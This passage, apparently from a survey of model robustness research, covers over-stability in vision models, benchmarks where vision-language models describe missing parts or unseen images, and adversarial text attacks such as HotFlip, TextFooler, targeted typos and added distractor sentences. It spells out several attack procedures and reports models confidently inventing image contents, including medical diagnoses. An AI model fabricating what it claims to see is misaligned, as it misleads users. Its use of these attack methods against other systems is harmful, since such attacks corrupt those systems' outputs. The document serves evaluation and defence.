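Suppose every aeroplane in a training set has wings, engines and a tail. A network that recognises only wings can label them all correctly, so training doesn't push it to learn about engines, and removing the engines later won't change its output. High accuracy on ordinary pictures can't reveal this gap, because the wings and engines always appear together. The team trained a second classifier on the ignored numbers and penalised the network whenever that classifier could predict the label from them.

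### Why resisting small changes can make over-stability worse

A defence against faint perturbations teaches a model to keep its answer under every change below some limit. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain why no such limit is safe. For a picture *x*, they define

*m*(*x*) = min size(*d*) such that a person gives *x* + *d* a different label.

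This resembles the formula for a model's robustness at one input, with a person in place of the model. However, measures such as L2 do not match human judgement. Replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changed the image by an L2 distance of 19, but with random noise of the same size, the photograph still showed the bird. So some pictures are further than *m*(*x*) from the original and still show the same thing.

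If the defence's limit *e* is no larger than *m*(*x*), the model may still misread one of those distant but harmless pictures, which is over-sensitivity. If *e* is larger than *m*(*x*), the limit includes a picture that a person would label differently, and the defence makes the model keep the old label, which is over-stability. A measure of size would avoid both errors only if it placed every picture with the same label closer than every picture with a different one. But anyone who had such a measure could classify any picture perfectly by copying the label of the nearest known example, so finding the measure is as hard as solving the original task.

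Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. For one network, it was mathematically proven that no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct answer on 87 per cent of the test digits. A change of that size can dim a white stroke from 1 to 0.6 and brighten the black background from 0 to 0.4, which is often enough to draw a different, fainter digit.

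The team made such digits, some with an algorithm and some by hand, and asked people to label them. People saw a new digit in 37 per cent of the algorithm's pictures and 88 per cent of the handmade ones. The network agreed with people on 60 per cent of the algorithm's pictures and 12 per cent of the handmade ones. A network that never changed its answer would have agreed on about 63 and 12 per cent, so the guarantee held almost perfectly, but it led the network to give wrong answers where people saw a new digit.

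Networks with milder defences, which resisted only changes below 0.1, were also more over-stable than undefended ones. Jacobsen (2019) had already reported a similar result in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. In 2020, though, MNIST was the only vision task on which defences worked against sizeable changes. The percentages don't apply to photographs, although the argument does.

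### Familiar objects with a part removed

In *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), Guo, Qian and colleagues ran an experiment close to the aeroplane example. They chose 118 pictures by hand, removed one expected part from each, mostly with an image-editing model, and checked every result. They then asked ten vision-language models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. The models correctly reported the part 93 to 98 per cent of the time on the original pictures, but correctly reported that it was not visible only 44 to 75 per cent of the time on the edited ones. The table shows results for five of the ten models.

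| Model | Original: correct | Edited: correct | Edited: "clearly visible" | Edited: "hard to see" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.9% | 75.4% | 22.9% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 58.5% | 24.6% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.2% | 57.6% | 25.4% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 95.8% | 47.5% | 51.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.3% | 44.1% | 16.1% | 39.8% |

A model that always reported the part as visible would score 100 per cent on the originals, so high scores on them are less impressive than they look. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest on the originals and lowest on the edited pictures, as one would expect if it leans towards "visible". But accuracy alone doesn't show how strongly a model claimed to see a missing part. Most of Claude's errors were "hard to see", and it chose "clearly visible" less often than any other model. Qwen 3.5 Flash chose "clearly visible" for more than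 half of the missing parts.

Guo and colleagues tried several ways to correct the errors. First they gave the models a simulated object detector result, which always reported that the part had not been found. When the models received this before their first answer, nine of the ten improved, but scores ranged only from 58 to 73 per cent. When they received it after their first answer and had to answer again, scores ranged from 48 to 82 per cent. Qwen 3.5 Plus gained most, rising from 48 to 74 per cent. The simulated result gave "undetected" with low confidence. The team intended this to represent a perfect detector finding nothing, but a model could reasonably have interpreted it as an unreliable reading.

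Image tools helped little. Three models could crop a picture, adjust its brightness and contrast, or convert it to pure black and white. Gemini 3 Flash Preview's score rose from 70 to 75 per cent and Qwen 3.5 Flash's from 48 to 52, while Qwen 3.5 Plus's stayed at 48. In one case, a model's crop clearly showed that an aeroplane was missing a tail surface, but the model attributed this to its own cropping.

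Longer reasoning did not help either. GPT-5.2 scored 65 per cent with no reasoning and 58 per cent at its highest reasoning setting, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

With 118 pictures, a score near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, and GPT-4o's lead over GPT-5.2 is one picture. Guo and colleagues describe the set as a way to show that the failure exists, not to rank models, and say that it does not establish a general limitation of such models. They also selected the pictures carefully, so the rates do not estimate how often users will encounter the problem.

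### Deleting three-quarters of the image tokens

In a vision-language model, an encoder turns a picture into a sequence of image tokens for the language model. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) deleted a random share of these tokens before they reached the language model. They tested the models on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. With 75 per cent of the tokens gone, the accuracy of two small open models, Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, fell by only about 3 per cent. Two larger models showed no steady decline, and did slightly better with a quarter of the tokens missing than with none missing.

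The ratio must be the share of image tokens deleted, although one formula in the paper defines it as the share *kept*, which would make the result much less surprising. The graph's caption reads "75% token removal", and the appendix lists ratios from 0 to 0.75, with 0 as the baseline. If the ratio were the share kept, the baseline would have no image tokens at all.

Lan and colleagues point out that the encoder mixes information between regions before it produces the tokens, so the remaining quarter of the tokens may still describe much of the picture. The result therefore doesn't mean that the models ignored the picture. For this reason, they also blacked out parts of the pictures themselves, and found that the models needed the picture but often answered correctly with only a quarter of it visible. Across seven models, accuracy on POPE was 94 to 98 per cent with intact pictures, 85 to 89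 per cent with half of the picture blacked out, 76 to 81 per cent with three-quarters blacked out, and 50 to 57 per cent, close to chance, with an entirely black picture.

The scoring also favours over-stable models. If the question is whether there is a dog and the black area hides it, "yes" still counts as correct, although nothing visible may support that answer. To deal with this, the team selected pictures that contained the object and altered only that object. When they blacked out a box around it, the models still answered "yes" in 44 to 84 per cent of cases. When they replaced it with something unrelated, which adds content rather than only removing it, six models still answered "yes" in 27 to 63 per cent of cases.

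Removing the object did affect the models, even when the answer stayed the same. Lan and colleagues measured

log *p*(yes) − log *p*(no),

where *p* is the probability that the model gives each answer. The average fell from 4.56 on intact pictures, which corresponds to odds of about 96 to 1 in favour of "yes", to 1.05 after the replacement, or about 3 to 1. A tester who records only the answers will miss most of that change.

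Offering an explicit "unknown" option made little difference. Under heavy noise, two models chose it about 80 per cent of the time, but four chose it in at most 3 per cent of cases. Six of the seven models never chose it when shown an entirely black picture, though this is hard to count as a failure, since "no" is a correct answer when someone asks whether a black picture contains a dog.

### Questions about images that were never sent

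In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions that referred to an image, such as a request to read a number plate, but attached no image. They tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models should have abstained and asked for the image, but on average they gave confident answers more than 60 per cent of the time.

The team calls these invented images mirages, and the answers could be very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas number plate and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. In a separate test, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. Diagnoses of disease, including heart attacks and skin cancers, outnumbered "normal"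 results and refusals combined. The prompt in this test also falsely stated that one image was attached.

The 60 per cent figure comes from replies classified by GPT-5. A reply counted as a mirage unless it mentioned a missing image or showed any sign of uncertainty, so the figure could include a few replies that described nothing. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90 and 100 per cent for most models. The rate was lower in the companies' own chat products than in their developer interfaces, unless the prompt mentioned an attachment. The 60 per cent figure is therefore a better guide to software built on these models than to the companies' own apps.

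### The mirage score

Asadi and colleagues also ran six established benchmarks without their images or video frames. They define

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images × 100%.

Without seeing the images, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 829 of the 1,730 questions (47.9 per cent) in MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level problems. With the images, it scored 76.0 per cent. Its mirage score, which is its score without images as a share of its score with them, is therefore 63 per cent. Across four models and six benchmarks, the average mirage score was 70 to 80 per cent.

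Part of any mirage score comes from lucky guesses. The paper describes the MMMU-Pro questions as having four options each, so random guessing would get 25 per cent right and give a mirage score of 25 ÷ 76.0, or 33 per cent. Subtracting 25 points from both of GPT-5.1's accuracies gives 22.9 ÷ 51.0, so the model keeps about 45 per cent of its advantage over guessing when the images are removed. Luck contributes even more on a yes-or-no benchmark. A mirage score of 70 to 80 per cent therefore does not mean that the models could work out that share of the answers from the text.

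The team's proposed remedy, B-Clean, discards every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. For three models on MMMU-Pro, this removed 75 per cent of the questions. Some questions can be removed by luck, because if three models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 58 per cent (1 − 0.75³) of four-option questions. The filter also tends to keep questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options, GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4 per cent on the remaining questions with the images present, below the 20 per cent expected from guessing. B-Clean can compare the models used to build it, as Asadi and colleagues say, but its scores are not absolute measures of vision. Reporting scores both with and without images keeps all the questions and shows how much the images add. Testers of audio models can make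 the same comparison by replacing the audio with silence.

### Expectation, clues in the question, or weak perception?

A model might describe something that is missing from an image because similar scenes usually contain it, because the wording of the question reveals the answer, or because the model processes the image too poorly to detect that anything is missing. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and the experiments support some more strongly than others.

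There is strong evidence that clues in the wording of questions help models score well on benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading vision-language models, and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average, though it can only have used patterns in the text. Naming the benchmark in the prompt also raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which suggests that the model had learned patterns from published test sets.

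GPT-5.1 did worse when it was told that the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when it was given the plain question. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested, and on MMMU-Pro the plain question gave better results in 23 subjects and the request to guess in 5. Asadi and colleagues infer that models work differently when they respond as though an image exists, but this is uncertain because the added instruction may also have made the model more cautious. Either way, benchmark designers will miss some questions that don't need an image if they look for them by asking models to guess, as they often do.

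Clues in the wording explain less of the results on *MissingBench-Verified*, because its questions only name a part and ask whether it is visible. Those results fit better with the explanation that models answer according to what is usually present, as engines are on aeroplanes. This explanation also fits the results for the objects that Lan and colleagues replaced, because the rest of the scene still suggested the original object.

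Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, tried to separate what a model expects from what it perceives. One of their pictures shows women playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball, and the model must complete the caption "Some women are playing __ on the beach". The researchers selected cases in which the model guessed wrongly from the text alone and kept its guess after receiving the picture. In those cases, four small open models still recognised that the correct activity, such as soccer, was in the picture 64 to 93 per cent of the time, but they rejected false alternatives, such as women playing volleyball, only 16 to 30 per cent of the time. This suggests that the models mostly perceived the right activity but still gave the answer they expected from the text.

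A general habit of answering "yes" could also produce much the same pattern, because the correct answer was always "yes" for the recognition questions and always "no" for the questions about false alternatives. The habit can't fully explain the pattern, since the same models rejected 53 to 61 per cent of the false alternatives in cases where the picture had corrected their first guess. But because of it, the recognition scores probably overstate how well the models perceived the pictures.

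The evidence that weak perception causes these errors is mostly indirect. Lan and colleagues found that tokens from different regions of a picture become more alike in the deeper layers of the encoder, which could blur small details, but they did not show that this causes the errors. Dedicated object detectors also struggled with the pictures in *MissingBench-Verified*. One of them, OWLv2, was right about only 42 per cent of the edited pictures at a setting where it found 80 per cent of the parts in the originals. It also confused similar objects, such as two kinds of hole in a drinking fountain. Some of the missing parts are evidently hard to judge, but if poor perception were the main problem for vision-language models, cropping and enlarging the pictures should have helped more than it did.

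Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for the failure inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They asked each model every question twice, once with its picture and once without. They labelled the response with the picture "mirage-like" if the response without it gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage" if the model objected to the missing picture. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell the two kinds of response apart while the picture was present. To stop the probe from relying on the topic, they trained it on paraphrases of the same question about the same picture that had received different labels.

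The probes were right 57 to 75 per cent of the time, depending on the model and benchmark, where guessing would give 50. A classifier that was given only the words of the response was right 45 to 67 per cent of the time. Using the difference between the activations with and without the picture raised the probe's accuracy to 71 to 97 per cent. That higher figure is less surprising, because the labels also came from comparing the two conditions. The labels are also imperfect, because a model may use a picture properly and still give the answer it would have given without one.

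Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text and ignores the picture. In the other, it forms something like a false picture internally and answers from that. They base this on differences between benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, Ovis2.5-2B gave the correct answer about 3.3 times as much probability when it had only the question text as when it had a bare prompt. On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, the text lowered that probability. Mirage-like answers were still common there, and the probes detected them best, so clues in the text can't easily explain them. The team presents the division as a hypothesis, since nobody has altered the activations to see whether the answers change. If it is right, rewriting test questions to remove clues won't prevent the second kind.

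These rates may be out of date, because the newest models tested were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, all older than the GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 that Zhao and colleagues attacked with altered pictures. But the experiments showed little sign of steady improvement from older models to newer ones. GPT-5.2 did no better than the much older GPT-4o at noticing missing parts, and Asadi and colleagues found that the newest version of a model sometimes produced more mirages than its predecessors.

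## How do altered or added words mislead a language model?

The gradient attacks on pictures don't carry over directly to text because words can't change by small amounts. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and an attacker who has the weights could nudge those numbers, but the result would almost never match a real token. The attacker has to choose among whole edits instead, such as swapping one letter or word for another. If each word in a 20-word sentence can either stay or be replaced by any of 50 others, the sentence has 51²⁰ versions, or about 10³⁴, so an attack has to find one that works while testing only a tiny fraction of them.

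### Using the gradient to pick a letter

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to guide the search. They attacked a classifier that read news stories letter by letter and sorted them into four topics. At each position, the classifier receives a row of zeros with a single 1 that marks which letter is there. Replacing a letter moves the 1, and the gradient estimates the effect on the loss *L*:

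change in *L* ≈ ∂*L*/∂(new letter) − ∂*L*/∂(old letter).

One gradient calculation scores every possible swap in the story, so the attack did not have to run the classifier separately for each one. To combine several edits, the attack kept the ten most promising versions of the story at each step and tried further edits on each.

Changing one letter was sometimes enough to make the classifier assign a news story to the wrong topic. When "mood" became "mooP" in a story about the South African township of Soweto, the classifier switched from world news, at 57 per cent confidence, to science and technology, at 95 per cent. When the attack could change up to a tenth of the letters, it made the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90 per cent confidence for more than 90 per cent of the stories. People's median accuracy fell only from 87.5 to 85.7 per cent.

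The classifier's internal representations suggest why it failed. After "local" was changed to "loral", the word with the nearest representation was "moral", and "local" was no longer among the five nearest. In effect, the edit gave the classifier a different word, whereas a reader uses the rest of the sentence to recover the intended one.

### Replacing words by trial and error

Without the model's weights, an attacker has no gradient to follow. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed an attack called TextFooler for someone who can only send text to a classifier and read its labels and confidence scores. It works as follows:

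1. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the classifier's score for the correct label falls. The word's importance is *F*(*X*) − *F*(*X* without the word), where *F* is that score and *X* is the sentence. If the deletion already changes the label, the attack also adds the rise in the new label's score.
2. It starts with the most important word, skipping common ones such as "the", and collects up to 50 possible replacements. These come from a table that gives each word a list of numbers, with similar lists for words of similar meaning. A replacement must be the same part of speech and have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original, where 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction.
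3. It tries each replacement in the sentence and has a second model, a sentence encoder, compare the meaning before and after. It discards replacements that fall below a set similarity.
4. If any remaining replacement changes the label, the attack uses the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word.

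The first step uses omission perturbations to measure each word's influence, and the later steps use commission perturbations to mislead the classifier.

Jin and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to classify text, and then tested the attack on it. On short film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0 to 11.5 per cent, with about 17 per cent of the words replaced. On longer reviews from the film website IMDB, it fell from 90.9 to 13.6 per cent, with only 6 per cent replaced. The attack queried the model an average of 166 times for each short review and 1,134 times for each long one, so it tried only a tiny fraction of the possible versions.

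### Do the replacements keep the meaning?

These results show a weakness in BERT only if the altered reviews still deserve their original labels. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, found that many did not. In one film review, TextFooler replaced "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" with "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT changed its label from positive to negative, as many human readers would.

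Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits scored 3.28 on average, and those of an earlier attack, GeneticAttack, scored 2.70. Jin and colleagues had instead asked their own judges whether the two sentences were similar. The difference in wording matters because people may call two sentences similar when they differ by only a few words, even if one of those words reverses the meaning.

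The team then tightened TextFooler's filters until people agreed, on average, that the altered texts kept their meaning. They raised the required similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added a grammar checker. Across five datasets, the share of attempted attacks that succeeded fell from 85–95 per cent to 5–15 per cent. The word-similarity filter accounted for most of the fall. When the team removed only this filter, the success rate rose to 53–87 per cent, while removing the grammar checker made almost no difference.

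Ebrahimi and colleagues had seen the same problem when they adapted their method to whole words. Under strict rules for preserving meaning, they found only 41 successful examples, 2 per cent of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. In one, a very negative review, replacing "good" with "terrific" made the classifier mislabel it, although a reader would see no reason to change the label.

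BERT may be less robust than these low success rates suggest. A filter strict enough to reject "motorbike" as a replacement for "ride" will also reject many acceptable replacements, so a more accurate filter might find more errors. A better search might also find more. When Morris and colleagues tried GeneticAttack's search with the same strict filters on short film reviews, its success rate was 12.0 per cent, compared with 10.6 per cent for TextFooler's search, but it needed more than 4,000 queries per review instead of 27.

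Later researchers responded to the objection that these attacks can change a text's meaning. The search in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021) can replace two-word phrases as single units and aims for as few replacements as possible. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) agrees that many adversarial examples lose the original meaning. It proposes a sentence encoder that is better at recognising opposites, and a new success measure meant to reflect an attack's real performance. *MathAttack* (2023) keeps the parts of an arithmetic problem that carry its logic unchanged while it alters other words, and people checked the results by hand to build a set of 300 problems. These methods make a change of meaning less likely, but an automatic similarity score can't rule one out, so testers still need people to check the edited items.

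### One question with a typo and with an extra sentence

Arithmetic makes this kind of checking easier, because anyone can work out whether an edit changes the answer. The table gives an invented example.

| Version | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Maya bakes 24 rolls and sells 9. How many rolls remain? | 15 |
| Typing error | Maya bakes 24 rolls and slels 9. How many rolls remain? | 15 |
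| Irrelevant sentence | Maya bakes 24 rolls and sells 9. Four of the rolls have seeds on top. How many rolls remain? | 15 |
| Relevant sentence | Maya bakes 24 rolls and sells 9. She gives 4 of the others to a neighbour. How many rolls remain? | 11 |

A model should read "slels" as "sells" without comment, because no other reading makes sense. It doesn't need to refuse to answer or ask what the word means. It should also ignore the seeds, and an answer of 11 to that version would suggest that it had subtracted the seeded rolls. The last version checks for the opposite mistake of ignoring every added sentence. A model that did this would pass the third test but fail the last.

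A typing error in a number is different because it changes the question. If Maya's 9 becomes an 8, the right answer to the question as written is 16, and no model could detect the error. If the 9 disappears, the question no longer has an answer.

### Typing errors and look-alike letters

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, tested how much harm carefully chosen typos can do. Their Adversarial Typo Attack uses four common typos: hitting a neighbouring key, doubling a letter, dropping a letter, and adding an extra space. For each edit, the attack uses the gradient to find the most influential words, tries a batch of random typos in them, and keeps the one that most raises the probability of the reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." The researchers chose this reply as the target because it suits any question, and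 measured success by the fall in accuracy.

They used three sets of questions: GSM8K (school arithmetic), BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects). They attacked the small open model Mistral-7B directly, then gave the same misspelt questions to larger models. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, by number of edits.

| Model | Task | No edits | 1 edit | 2 edits | 4 edits | 8 edits |
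|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 43.7 | 38.6 | 35.4 | 27.1 | 19.2 |
| | BBH | 50.0 | 46.8 | 43.1 | 39.1 | 34.6 |
| | MMLU | 54.6 | 51.1 | 49.3 | 44.8 | 42.7 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | GSM8K | 68.5 | 66.7 | 62.8 | 57.9 | 53.4 |
| | BBH | 65.6 | 64.0 | 62.8 | 58.3 | 56.4 |
| | MMLU | 68.4 | 66.1 | 64.8 | 62.1 | 60.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GSM8K | 72 | 68 | 66 | 62 | 58 |
| | BBH | 69 | 68 | 65 | 61 | 59 |
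| | MMLU | 67 | 65 | 63 | 59 | 56 |

Eight edits cut Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K by more than half, and that of Mixtral and GPT-3.5 Turbo by about a fifth. The larger models may be less sensitive to typos, but the comparison favours them because the typos weren't chosen to mislead them specifically.

Random typos did far less damage than chosen ones. On GSM8K, random typos lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 43.7 to 39.2 per cent, whereas four chosen typos lowered it to 27.1. Gemma-7B, another small model, scored 39.9 per cent without typos and 40.3 with random ones, but four chosen typos reduced its accuracy to 29.8. As with image noise, a test that uses only random errors can make a model look safe when an attacker could mislead it. The random result is more relevant, though, to ordinary users who type carelessly.

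In one of the team's examples, the question misspelled "year" as "yar" and "has" as "haas". The model confused this year's figures with last year's, and the mistake carried through to the final answer. When a model works step by step, one misread word can therefore lead to a series of errors.

All these models date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones may do much better. Ismailov and Asanova's deletion test suggests that the commercial models of 2025 tolerate damaged text well. But the deletions didn't target the words that most affected each model's output, so the test doesn't show how the models would respond to typos chosen to mislead them.

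Most research on typos has used English, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026), which tests errors specific to Japanese. Many people who write Chinese or Japanese type the sound of a word and then choose the characters from a list, so a slip can produce a correctly written but wrong word. An English-style test that scrambles letters would miss such errors. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) extends typo testing beyond English.

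Look-alike characters are more likely to come from an attacker than from a careless typist. Gan and colleagues excluded digits substituted for letters, as in "5umm3r", because users usually notice and correct them. The Latin letter "a" and its Cyrillic counterpart look the same in most typefaces, but a computer stores them as different characters, so swapping them changes the tokens a model receives. People also disguise words to avoid moderation. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding spaces or dots between letters drastically changed the toxicity score that Google's Perspective tool gave a text.

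### Sentences that should change nothing

Another way to avoid disputes about replaced words is to add text without changing the original. Jia and Liang (2017) did this in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* because changing even one word of a paragraph can drastically alter its meaning. They used SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and ended each paragraph with an added sentence that resembled an answer but was about something else.

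To make the sentence, a program first altered the question. In "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it changed "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign". It then took a false answer of the same type as the real one, "Central Park", and combined it with the altered question to form a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers corrected the grammar of these sentences and removed any that contradicted the real answer. The attack tried up to five approved sentences on each model and kept the one that did the most harm.

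Jia and Liang scored answers by F1, which measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. Across 16 models, the average score fell from 75.4 to 36.4 per cent when the test used the most harmful of several approved sentences, and to about 47 per cent when it used one picked at random. People's scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5 per cent in the worst-case version, and only to 89.2 in the random one. Much of the larger drop came from ordinary mistakes, because a person is more likely to slip when the test counts the worst of several attempts.

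Nonsense was even more effective. An attack that searched for any ten misleading words, including words from the question, reduced the average F1 of four models to 6.7 per cent.

The model's answers make it look over-sensitive, but Jia and Liang attribute the error to over-stability, because the model treats a sentence about NBC as though it were about ABC. Both descriptions can be true, since a model that misses the difference between the two names will accept the new sentence as evidence and change its answer.

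### Irrelevant facts in arithmetic problems

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, applied the same idea to arithmetic. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. A further test, GSM-NoOp, added a statement that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and the open model Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

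| Model | Without the irrelevant statement | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

To help the models, Mirzadeh and colleagues first showed them eight solved versions of the same problem, with different numbers and without the irrelevant statement. The stronger models' scores barely changed, though some weaker models improved a lot. The team suggests that the models match problems to patterns from their training instead of reasoning formally. The results would also fit a narrower explanation, that the models learned to use every number they receive because school problems rarely include unnecessary ones. That would be a bad habit in a chatbot, whose users add all kinds of detail, but it wouldn't show that the model can't reason.

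Some of the added statements are also less clearly irrelevant than the kiwis. One problem asks how much more the bread costs than the muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer ignores the donation, but a person might reasonably compare only the cost of what the buyer keeps. A human test like Jia and Liang's would show how much of the fall comes from such ambiguity.

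The paper also reports smaller falls when only the names or numbers changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that those falls would not be statistically significant under a test that other researchers prefer. That concern applies less to the larger falls in the table. GPT-4o lost about 32 percentage points, while its scores on different versions of the harder problems typically varied by 4 or 5.

Later studies have found the same weakness in newer models. *BanglaMATH* (2025) tested models on Bangla school problems for grades 6 to 8. The two best, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, both lost about 20 per cent of accuracy when two irrelevant statements were added. *DAGGER* (2026) explains that a random sentence about the weather stands out and is easy to ignore, so its Bangla test adds facts about the people, places and events already in the problem.

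*Lost in the Noise* (2026) measured attention in a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Attention is the weight that a model gives to each earlier token as it generates the next one. The model gave far more attention to irrelevant words when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. The irrelevant words may have misled the model, but it might also attend to them more when it is already struggling. Reducing that attention and measuring whether accuracy improves would help separate the two explanations.

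Training may help too. *Cutting Through the Noise* (2024) adds irrelevant quantities to arithmetic problems without changing their solutions and reports that models trained on the altered problems are more robust.

### Do cats confuse reasoning models?

The irrelevant statements in GSM-NoOp had to suit each problem. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for text that an attacker could add to any maths problem. They aimed to mislead DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but ran the search on DeepSeek V3, which is faster and cheaper. GPT-4o proposed additions to a problem, V3 tried to solve the altered problem, and a third model judged the answer. If V3 was still right, GPT-4o revised the addition, up to 20 times.

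The search misled V3 on 574 of the 1,618 problems it had originally solved, or 35 per cent. Of those 574 altered problems, 114 also misled R1. When the researchers checked the R1 failures by hand, only 60 per cent of the altered problems had kept their original meaning. R1's answer was wrong in about 80 per cent of those, so roughly half of the apparent successes were genuine errors. A language model that writes the edits can change the meaning of a text, just as a synonym table can.

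From these cases, the team took three sentences that could be added to any problem: advice to save at least a fifth of one's earnings, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" They added the sentences to 225 problems and reported that the three together tripled R1's error rate, from 1.5 to 4.5 per cent. For a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, the combined error rate was 8.0 per cent, 2.83 times its usual rate.

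The combined figures are weaker evidence than they look. They count a problem as a failure if *any* of the three sentences leads to a wrong answer, which gives the model three chances to fail. If a model makes random errors on 1.5 per cent of its attempts, three attempts will produce at least one error on up to

1 − 0.985³ ≈ 4.4 per cent

of problems, even if the added sentences have no effect. The same calculation for the smaller model gives about 8.3 per cent. If the usual rates are averages over single attempts, as they appear to be, chance alone could account for both combined results.

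The results for individual sentences are more useful. The savings advice multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, and the suggested answer doubled it. According to the abstract, the remark about cats more than doubles the chance of an error, but the paper's results show no increase for R1 and an error rate 1.24 times as high for the smaller model, assuming they list the sentences in the same order. Even a doubling from 1.5 per cent would mean only three or four more wrong answers in 225. The suggested answer is also arguably relevant to the problem, because a user who asks whether the result is around 175 is offering a guess, and the model may give it some weight, as a person might.

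The added sentences may have had more effect on the length of the answers. With them, 28 per cent of R1's responses were more than 1.5 times as long as its responses to the original problems. The figure was 26 per cent for OpenAI's o1 and 17 per cent for o3-mini. About 5 per cent of R1's responses were more than four times as long. Longer reasoning costs more and keeps users waiting, even when the answer is right. But a reasoning model's responses vary in length between attempts, so a fair measure would compare these rates with the rates from repeated attempts at the unaltered problem.

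## What happens when a question leaves something out?

A sentence about seeded rolls leaves every original fact in place, so a model can still reach the right answer by ignoring it. Deleting a fact, however, may leave the question with no right answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed a medicine at 5 mg per kilogram. The owner asks a chatbot how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

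Suppose the full message had said that Bella, a spaniel, weighs 12 kg, which makes the dose 60 mg. Deleting "a spaniel" doesn't change the dose, so the model should still answer 60 mg. If the weight is deleted instead, the model can't calculate the dose and should ask for the weight or decline to name a dose.

Other deletions make a request ambiguous. For example, someone might ask a chatbot to translate an email for a colleague in Brussels but leave out "into French". The colleague might read French or Dutch. The chatbot can ask which language to use, or translate into French and state that assumption. Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish underspecified context, where a needed fact is missing, from underspecified intent, where it is unclear what the user wants.

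Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define a missing fact exactly. Write *F*(*P*, *Q*) for the set of answers to the question *Q* that follow from the facts *P*. Removing a fact *p* creates a missing premise if

|*F*(*P*, *Q*)| = 1 but |*F*(*P* without *p*, *Q*)| ≠ 1,

where the bars count the answers. Without the breed, exactly one dose still follows from the message. Without the weight, none does. But the definition can't say what to do about the email, where a sensible assistant might simply pick a language.

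### Removing words until the question means nothing

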